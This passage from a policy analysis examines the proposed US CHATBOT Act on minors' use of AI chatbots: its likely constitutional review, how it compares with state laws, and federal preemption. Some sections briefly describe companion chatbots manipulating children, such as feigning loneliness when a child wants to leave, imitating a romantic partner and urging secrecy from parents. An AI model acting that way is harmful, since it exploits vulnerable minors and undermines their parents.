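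### How the drafting affects the level of review

Committee staff told Axios they wanted a law that courts would not strike down. The April text focuses on settings instead of content, which should help it survive a challenge.

The exemption for educational products is riskier. A challenger would argue that it makes the law content-based, because a judge has to look at what a chatbot talks about to decide whether it is exempt. The government would answer that the exemption depends on the product's purpose and favours no opinion or subject, since a tutor in any subject qualifies.

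The Texas law had a similar problem, because it exempts emergency services and some organisations that run college admission tests from its consent rules. The Fifth Circuit was not troubled by these exemptions, partly because they applied only to consent and did not set the scope of the whole law. The CHATBOT Act's educational exemption, by contrast, is in the definition that the rest of the bill depends on, so the whole bill could face strict scrutiny if a court found the exemption content-based.

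The Texas law also had a clause telling courts to keep the rest of the law if they struck down any part. The version of the bill that the sponsors sent to the Senate Commerce Committee has no such clause. Federal courts usually try to save the rest of a statute anyway, but if they struck down the exemption, the bill would cover every maths tutor and language app. Congress could reduce the risk by adding such a clause and defining exempt products by their features.

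### Consent for teens

The government would defend the consent rule as a rule about contracts and data. Much like the downloads in Texas, opening an account means accepting terms that few 14-year-olds understand and handing over personal information. A parent also has to consent only once, and only to an account.

Challengers would probably respond by citing *Brown*. The bill would stop a 17-year-old from opening an account for any purpose, including schoolwork and politics, unless a parent agreed. Challengers could also use Ozerden's reasoning about existing tools, but the government would reply that few parents use them.

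The Texas order also concerns app stores, whereas the CHATBOT Act would regulate the service where teenagers read and write, which is harder to describe as merely commercial. The consent rule would have a good chance of surviving in the Fifth Circuit. The outcome elsewhere is uncertain, and Justice Kavanaugh's comment on the Mississippi law suggests that at least one conservative justice would need persuading.

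### Compulsory accounts for children

Family accounts for under-13s are easier to defend. COPPA's consent rule for this age group has stood for more than 25 years. Florida is also allowed, for now, to keep even 13-year-olds off some platforms regardless of what their parents want, whereas the CHATBOT Act would let parents give permission.

But if parents wanted an ordinary account for a 12-year-old, the government could hardly claim to be supporting their decision. A court might still consider the intrusion small, because the parents could loosen the controls and ignore the chat log.

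### Default settings

Switching off payments raises few questions about speech, but switching off notifications, badges and unprompted messages raises harder ones. The government would call these product features that encourage children to keep using a service, and stress that a parent can turn them back on. The companies would argue that notifications and badges are messages, and therefore speech.

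Rulings on a California law suggest that a court might allow one of the CHATBOT Act's defaults and reject another. The California law restricts personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents. The trial judge let much of it stand but blocked its limits on notifications at night and during school hours. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, largely agreed to leave the rules on feeds in place. But it blocked a default setting that hid the number of "likes" on a post, because that rule restricted particular information.

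The time limit would probably attract the strongest challenge. The locked half-hour limit would restrict how long teens without family accounts may read and ask questions. A judge might accept that a limit reduces harm from long conversations but find half an hour far too short for a student writing an essay. The limit applies to every subject, so it should get intermediate scrutiny unless the exemptions make it depend on content.

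The bill could also be struck down for vagueness, since courts require clearer wording in laws that affect speech. The Fifth Circuit rejected a vagueness argument against the Texas law partly because app developers can rely in good faith on common industry standards for age ratings. The April text gives chatbot companies no similar protection when they decide which time limit is "most protective".

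### Access to the chat log

Courts have little precedent on this question. Supporters would say that the parent, not the government, decides whether to read the log. They would add that the Supreme Court has recognised parents' right to direct their children's upbringing since the 1920s, and that the bill would only give parents a means to exercise it.

Challengers would answer that federal law would create the record and require the company to hand it over. A teenager who knows this may avoid asking about religion, sexuality or politics. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing to deliver communist propaganda from abroad, reasoning that many would be afraid to ask. Those readers were adults and feared the government, so the case supports a teenager's claim only indirectly.

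A court would probably uphold the log for an eight-year-old, but a 17-year-old would have a better case against it, especially if her parents opened the family account only to unlock homework reminders.

### AI labels

The government can require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 decision on lawyers' advertising. The disclosure must be reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. A notice that a chatbot is software easily meets the first condition, and Thayer reasonably expects such labels to survive.

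The companies could argue that *Zauderer* covers advertising, not conversations. They could also object to how often the label appears. A label every half hour should be safe, but a court might find one that reappeared every minute unduly burdensome because it would interrupt the conversation so much.

### The advertising ban

Advertising gets less protection than other speech, and the ban still lets companies show advertisements based on a minor's latest prompt, which should count in its favour under intermediate scrutiny. The best precedent for the companies is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down Vermont's limits on using doctors' prescription records for marketing. Vermont had let others use the same records for other purposes, and the CHATBOT Act likewise singles out one use of data. But the Act protects children's data from the company that collected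 it, which is a stronger reason than Vermont had. The ban would probably survive, if the August substitute still contains it.

### The August duties on obscene material and suicide

Both duties are content-based, and Thayer had advised legislators in April to avoid content-based rules. The duty on obscene material is still fairly safe because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity. Under *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), Congress could extend it to material that is obscene for minors but not for adults. A company could still argue that it cannot tell which material is covered and would have to block sex education to be safe, but a duty of reasonable efforts weakens that argument.

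Whether the suicide duty would survive depends heavily on its wording. In 2014, in the case of a former nurse who had urged strangers online to kill themselves, the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on advising or encouraging suicide but upheld its ban on assisting it, even when the assistance consisted only of words. Senator Curtis's office describes the new duty as covering material assistance, which would be permissible under that ruling. Cruz's phrase "facilitating suicidal ideation" might also cover speech that the ruling protects.

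After the committee vote, Cruz also spoke of protecting children from content that "glorifies suicide", according to the Senate Commerce Committee. A duty that broad could cover a discussion of *Romeo and Juliet*, and a court applying strict scrutiny would probably reject it. Supporters could cite a 2019 case in which Massachusetts's highest court upheld the conviction of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend by text and phone to kill himself. But she had pressured one vulnerable person, and a rule limited to that kind of pressure would be much narrower than one covering all content that glorifies suicide.

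The duty to refer minors to crisis services requires companies to deliver a short, factual message. Notifying a parent raises more questions about privacy than about speech.

### Adults who want to stay anonymous

The Reason Foundation argues that adults would have to give up anonymous speech to prove they are not minors. Thayer answers that courts protect anonymity because speakers fear retaliation or being shunned, and nobody else is present when a person talks to a chatbot. But the conversation is stored, so a woman who asks how to leave a violent husband, or an employee who asks how to report fraud, has good reason not to want an identity document attached to the question.

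After the pornography ruling, a court might still consider an age check a modest burden. It might also hold that the bill is not responsible for age checks, because the April text doesn't require them. Challengers would need evidence that the threat of penalties had led companies to demand documents, and that evidence would be hard to get before the law took effect.

### What would decide the case

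The outcome would depend mostly on the level of review, which depends partly on what judges think a chatbot is. If they compare ChatGPT to a library, *Brown* becomes the natural precedent and they would probably strike down the consent rule. Thayer rejects the comparison because no librarian encourages a child to fall in love and keep it secret from her parents. That is a fair description of some companion chatbots but a poor one of a general assistant that a student uses for chemistry.

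If judges see a chatbot as a product, rules on badges and memory resemble safety standards for a toy, and the government can easily defend them. This comparison is weaker for time limits and consent, which regulate access to a chatbot's answers as well as its design. Judges could also compare chatbots to social networks, for which recent rulings favour intermediate scrutiny. Thayer thinks chatbots deserve less protection than social networks because their users are not talking to other people. A judge could conclude that they deserve more, because people often use general chatbots to look things up.

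One teenager might use a chatbot for research and another might use the same chatbot as a romantic companion. This range of uses would help the government if a trade association challenged the whole law, because *Moody* requires such a challenger to show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. A 17-year-old whose father had refused to let her have an account for schoolwork could bring a narrower case with a better chance of success. But under a 2025 Supreme Court ruling on injunctions, a court that agreed with her would normally block the law only as it applied to her.

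## What the bill would add to state laws, and which it would override

Several states have passed their own chatbot laws while Congress has debated the CHATBOT Act. The bill would set a federal minimum and probably leave most stricter state rules in place, though it protects state rules for teenagers less clearly than those for younger children.

Most state proposals fail. PYMNTS cites a count of 464 state bills since 2025, but that includes bills on AI in healthcare and similar areas as well as chatbot safeguards. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen's tracker, *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, lists five Missouri bills to protect minors that failed this year. One would have let parents waive its limits on manipulative features, much as the CHATBOT Act would let parents turn rewards and notifications back on.

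### California

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, it could well cover ChatGPT. The definition has no "primary function" test, so it can also cover a companion inside a social media app. The law exempts some video game characters and voice-controlled speakers, and tools for customer service, internal research and technical assistance. The CHATBOT Act's April text lists almost the same business tools in almost the same words, so its sponsors may have borrowed from California.

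SB 243 requires a company to have a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm for users of any age. The protocol must include referrals to crisis services, and the company must publish its details. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Few teenagers would see that reminder on ChatGPT if OpenAI is right that less than 2 percent of them chat for more than three hours straight.

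The law's rule on sexual content requires reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct. It might not cover written role-play of the kind Megan Garcia alleges. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, summarises the rule more broadly, as preventing "sexually explicit material".

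SB 243 requires no parental controls, but it lets anyone injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

In October 2025, Governor Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or sexual conduct, among other things. Newsom warned that such broad restrictions might end up banning minors from these products altogether.

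Steve Padilla, the state senator who wrote SB 243, then introduced SB 1119, which covers crisis protocols, parental controls and outside audits. The California Senate passed it by 39 votes to 0, and Newsom signed it in September. Known as "Adam's Law", it was one of 13 child safety bills he signed together, according to Lau and colleagues. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the package also limits chatbot sessions.

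California has moved closer to the CHATBOT Act by requiring parental controls, but it has also added independent inspection, which the federal bill does not include. Under California's usual rule, SB 1119 would take effect on 1 January 2027, although a law can set later dates for particular duties.

### Washington, Colorado and New York

Washington's HB 2225 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has some of the most detailed rules on how companion chatbots may interact with minors. The chatbot must disclose every hour that it is AI, and the company must prevent sexually explicit content. The company must also take reasonable measures against manipulative techniques, such as pretending to be lonely when a child wants to leave, imitating a romantic partner or encouraging the child to keep secrets from parents. These rules apply if the company knows that the user is a minor or aims the chatbot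 at minors. The attorney general and injured users can sue.

The CHATBOT Act's April text has no comparable requirement. A parent could limit a boy's time with a chatbot girlfriend, but the company would not have to block messages begging him to stay.

Colorado's HB 1263, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the term "conversational artificial intelligence service", which is not limited to companions (Colorado General Assembly, *House Bill 26-1263*, 2026). Colorado Senate Democrats' *Bills to Establish Guardrails for AI Chatbots, AI in Healthcare Pass Committee* describes a clear notice to minors that the chatbot is AI and a ban on rewards that encourage engagement. The law has significant exemptions, which Fox and Shah (2026) suggest in *Colorado's New Chatbot Law May Be Defined By Its Carveouts* may matter more than its duties.

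Cynthia Montoya, whose daughter Juliana Peralta died after using Character.AI, opposed the Colorado bill as too weak. According to the Miami Herald, she objected that it would require new protections only where "technically feasible", which she feared would let companies decide what to do. A court could reject a company's claim that a protection wasn't feasible, but the company would know far more than the state about what its software can do. The "reasonable efforts" that Cruz describes in the August substitute could lead to similar disputes.

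New York's law on AI companions has been in force since November 2025 and protects adults as well as minors. It requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. It also requires a notice at least every three hours that the companion is not human. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. Nebraska enacted protections for minors this year. Public Citizen classifies them as dealing with "extreme harms" instead of manipulative features.

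### How the bill compares

The table uses the CHATBOT Act's April text and the sponsors' descriptions of the August duties.

| Law | Chatbots covered | Harmful content | Features that prolong use | Parental controls | Who can enforce it | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 and SB 1119 | Companions | Crisis protocol; measures against some sexual content for known minors | Break reminder every three hours | Required by SB 1119 | Injured users, under SB 243 | January 2026; SB 1119 probably January 2027 |
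| Washington, HB 2225 | Companions | Crisis protocol; no sexually explicit content for minors | Measures against listed manipulative techniques | None | Attorney general and injured users | January 2027 |
| Colorado, HB 1263 | Conversational AI services, with exemptions | Protections where technically feasible | No rewards that encourage engagement by minors | None in the sponsors' summary | State authorities; private suits unclear | January 2027 |
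| New York's companion law | Companions | Crisis protocol | Notice every three hours, but no limit on use | None | Attorney general | November 2025 |
| CHATBOT Act | Services that are primarily chatbots | Reasonable efforts against obscene material and assisting suicide; crisis referral | Time limit; rewards and notifications off at first | Family account with full chat log | FTC; states for account and consent rules | One year after enactment |

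No state appears to require companies to give parents a full chat log, or to make children under 13 use a family account. The bill's locked time limit for teens without a family account also seems to be new.

The Texas app store law already requires parental consent for teenagers to download chatbot apps, but a 16-year-old whose parent refuses the ChatGPT app can still create an account on the website. The CHATBOT Act would require consent for the account itself, however the teenager reached the service.

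The bill lacks several protections that states have or will soon have. It does not provide for outside audits, lawsuits by injured users or published crisis protocols, and its sponsors have described no rule against chatbots that make children feel guilty for leaving. If its "primary function" test survived the August markup, the bill would also not cover chatbots inside larger apps, which California's law can cover. It would change the most in states with no chatbot law, where nearly all its requirements would be new. In California it would mainly add the chat log, consent and stricter default settings.

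### What the bill would override

Congress can preempt, or override, every state law on a subject or only those that conflict with federal law. Section 9 of the text that the sponsors sent to the Senate Commerce Committee in April would override a related state law "only to the extent that" the law conflicts with a provision of the act.

A state law conflicts most clearly with a federal one when a company cannot obey both. Courts also find a conflict when a state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver sued under state-level law because her car had no airbag. Honda could have complied with both that law and federal safety rules by fitting one, but the Supreme Court held that her claim conflicted with the federal rules because they deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint.

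Chatbot companies could use the same reasoning to argue that Congress wanted parents to decide and that a stricter state rule takes that decision away. But section 9 refers to a conflict with "a provision" of the act, which suggests that a company would have to identify a particular requirement, not just the act's general purpose.

The precedent under COPPA is more favorable to the states. COPPA overrides state rules that are "inconsistent" with its own, but in *Jones v. Google* the federal appeals court that covers California held that it does not block state claims based on requirements that match or supplement COPPA's.

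Under Section 9, the act also would not stop a state from enacting a law that provides "greater protection to children". The main rule on conflicts is "subject to" this safeguard, so a stricter state law for children should remain in force even if a company found some tension between the two.

### Why teenagers are less protected

The bill defines "child" as someone under 13, so the safeguard for "greater protection to children" leaves out teenagers if read literally. The bill repeatedly refers to a "child or teen" elsewhere, so a court could conclude that Congress left teens out on purpose.

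This may be a drafting mistake. The bill's full name begins with "Children's Health" even though many of its rules concern teenagers, and its sponsors have not explained why it should protect state rules for a 12-year-old more strongly than those for a 13-year-old. But courts usually apply a statute's own definitions, and a company sued under a state law would have a strong reason to insist on them.

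The omission would not by itself override stricter state rules for teens, which would survive unless they conflicted with the act. Most of them probably would not conflict. But states would have to defend them without the extra safeguard, and the companies' argument about parental choice would be more likely to succeed. All five teenagers in the best-known death cases were 13 or older, so state rules would have weaker protection for the ages at which they may matter most.

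Neither Cruz's remarks nor the Senate Commerce Committee's announcement mentions state law, so it is unclear whether the August substitute changed section 9. A broad override of state law seems unlikely. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking for one national standard in its letter on the markup, and Democrats would have had good reason to demand a recorded vote on a bill that overrode their states' laws. The substitute could have made the smaller correction, adding "or teens" to the safeguard, without anyone mentioning it.

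### A rule that survives and a rule that does not

The CHATBOT Act would almost certainly not override California's break reminder requirement. Suppose a 15-year-old in San Diego has her mother's consent but no family account. The Act would lock her time limit and switch off messages the chatbot generates without a prompt, while California would still require a reminder after three hours. The company could obey both laws by showing the reminder as an on-screen notice, outside the chatbot's replies. If the locked limit ended her session after an hour, California would not require a reminder.

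The bill would override a state law that conflicts with it, but only to the extent of the conflict. Suppose a state banned companies from showing parents the conversations of anyone aged 16 or over. If a father opened a family account for his 16-year-old son and asked for the log, federal law would require the company to provide it, overriding the state ban. The ban would still apply to a 16-year-old without a family account, because the bill gives that child's parents no access.

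If the state rule also covered 12-year-olds, the state could argue that privacy from a parent is "greater protection" for a child. A court would probably resist that argument, because it would let a state cancel one of the main controls Congress required. But the April text does not define "greater protection," and the dispute over the chat log is largely about whether reading a child's conversations protects the child.

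Whether the act would override Washington's hourly notice is less certain. Under the April text, a mother with a family account could set the AI label to appear every four hours, or turn it off. If her son is 11, Washington can rely on the safeguard for children to keep its hourly notice. If he is 15, the company could argue that the state is overriding a choice the act gives to his mother. Washington would answer that she can still control the federal label while the company also shows the state's notice. Washington's argument is probably better, but the company could not have raised the issue at all if the safeguard covered teens. The August substitute may have removed this problem by making the AI notice compulsory.

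A state ban on companion chatbots for teens would raise the question more directly. A company could obey both laws by refusing all minors, since nothing in the CHATBOT Act requires it to accept them. But the ban would prevent parents from giving the permission that is central to the act. Companies would compare this conflict to *Geier*, and the state would reply that the act lets parents refuse an account but does not entitle them to one.

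Bereaved families could probably still sue. In a 2002 case about a boat without a propeller guard, the Supreme Court ruled that similar wording about a state "law or regulation" did not cover ordinary injury claims. A company could still argue that a particular claim conflicted with the act, for example if a family said the company should have refused to let a parent lengthen the time limit.

### The wider dispute over state AI laws

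House Republicans initially proposed a much broader override. Their December 2025 drafts of children's online safety bills would have overridden any state law that "relates to" the federal provisions. Courts in other areas of law have read those words to cover state rules that merely have a connection with the federal subject. Such a clause could override California's audit requirement even though no federal rule forbids audits.

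The text of the KIDS Act, the House's package, that a House committee considered in March had separate clauses on state law for different subjects. The compromise the House passed in June lets states keep stricter laws, so the two chambers are closer on preemption than they were in the spring.

The Senate bill counts 17-year-olds as teens, but a 22 June version of the KIDS Act, published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), generally defines a minor as someone under 17 and so treats them as adults in most of its text. If negotiators combined the two bills, they would still have to choose which definition determined whose state protections survived.

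Stan reported on 10 June that the White House was negotiating a larger deal, which would block state AI regulation for three years in exchange for KOSA, federal age verification and the NO FAKES Act, a bill on unauthorised digital copies of people's voices and likenesses. Marsha Blackburn was leading work on the text. Free-speech groups objected to the package.

The value of this trade for children would depend on its exceptions. A general block on state AI regulation could suspend SB 243 and Washington's law for three years. KOSA mainly addresses social media and other online platforms, so parents could lose a ban on manipulative chatbots even if they gained a duty of care on Instagram.

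By contrast, President Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for a national AI framework but, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026), asked Congress not to preempt state "child safety protection" laws. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, says the threat of preemption has discouraged other state AI rules, while chatbot bills for minors have moved ahead. If the June package had kept that exception, most of the laws in the table should have been safe from preemption.

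A bipartisan House draft would also have overridden only some state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a framework from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Its three-year override was aimed at state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). It would be hard to argue that this covers a rule about how a finished chatbot treats a 14-year-old, but easier to argue that it covers a ban on training models with minors' conversations.

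### One national rule or many state rules

Companies reasonably complain that state laws differ. *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorts the requirements in state and federal bills into six groups, from AI notices to data protection and liability, and finds that even the timing and format of the notices vary. A small company has to work out whether its product counts as a companion in Washington State and a conversational service in Colorado. It may also need to know each user's location as well as their age.

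The complaint is weaker when a company can comply with all the state laws at once. A company that reminds every minor every hour that its chatbot is AI should meet the timing requirement in Washington, California and New York, and it can use the same crisis protocol in all three. None of the state laws in the table appears to forbid what another requires. Companies would have a much stronger case for a single rule if one state required them to give parents the chat log and another prohibited it.

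National rules would protect children in states without chatbot laws, including a teenager who moves to one from California. A federal minimum would do this without overriding stricter state laws, so the main question is whether Congress should also prevent states from going further.

Lisa Callan, the state representative who sponsored Washington's law, supports national consistency but did not want to wait for it. "Lives are being lost, so we have to act," she said in Tech Policy Press' *States Step In Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*. She worried that federal preemption might weaken what states had already done. She has been right about speed so far, since SB 243 had been in force for almost four months when Cruz introduced his bill.

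States can also test different approaches. After a year or two, researchers could compare complaints and crisis referrals in Washington, which restricts manipulative replies, with those in states that only require notices. The comparison would be rough because companies may change their chatbots nationwide, and it would be even harder to make if federal law barred states from setting stricter rules.

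### Google and the drafting of state laws

The industry may still influence state laws. McQue reported for NPR in September that Google was helping to write state chatbot laws while seeking exemptions for some important products. Lobbyists often offer draft wording, and a legislator with a small staff may need technical help to define a chatbot. The risk is that a company will knowingly offer wording that exempts one of its products without the legislator realizing it.

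Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes criticisms of similar bills in six states, including that they exempt chatbots built into other products, limit lawsuits and use narrow tests of when a company knows that a user is a minor. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" before a company could be liable under its disclosure rules. Arizona's required child-specific disclosures only for minors with accounts. One critic called such provisions a "technical loophole", because a company could strongly suspect that a user without an account was 14 and still not have to do anything extra for that user.

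The CHATBOT Act's April text shares some of these weaknesses. It covers only services that are primarily chatbots, gives families no right to sue and defines a user as someone with an account or profile. But its knowledge standard is broader than Hawaii's because it includes implied knowledge. The resemblance does not show that Google influenced the federal bill, since senators could have chosen the same limits to protect small businesses or avoid a constitutional challenge.

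The industry does not always agree on the wording either. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, also criticised the knowledge provisions in these bills, but on different grounds from the safety advocates. In Colorado, no company or organisation had registered to lobby against HB 1263 by late February, according to KUNC's *AI chatbots operating in Colorado would have to take steps* (2026). Companies may have found the bill acceptable, or the debate may have barely begun.

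Lobbying of this kind strengthens the case for a federal minimum, because a weak state law could not lower it. It also gives states a reason to resist a federal maximum, under which companies would need to win an exemption only once, in Congress, and no state could close it.

### Where the talks stand

As of early December 2026, the White House, House and Senate have shown no public sign of having agreed on how far to override state AI laws. The June bargain has not become law. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported after the August markup that several senators had called the House package "toothless", so agreement on state laws alone would not have settled the two chambers' differences.

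The change of majority in January makes a broad override of state laws less likely, because Democrats pressed the House to let states keep stricter rules, but it may not make national legislation less likely. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the election could still bring a federal standard.

Washington's and Colorado's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the CHATBOT Act lapses. If its sponsors reintroduce it, they could remove most of the doubt about whether it would override stricter state rules for teenagers by adding "or teens" to section 9.
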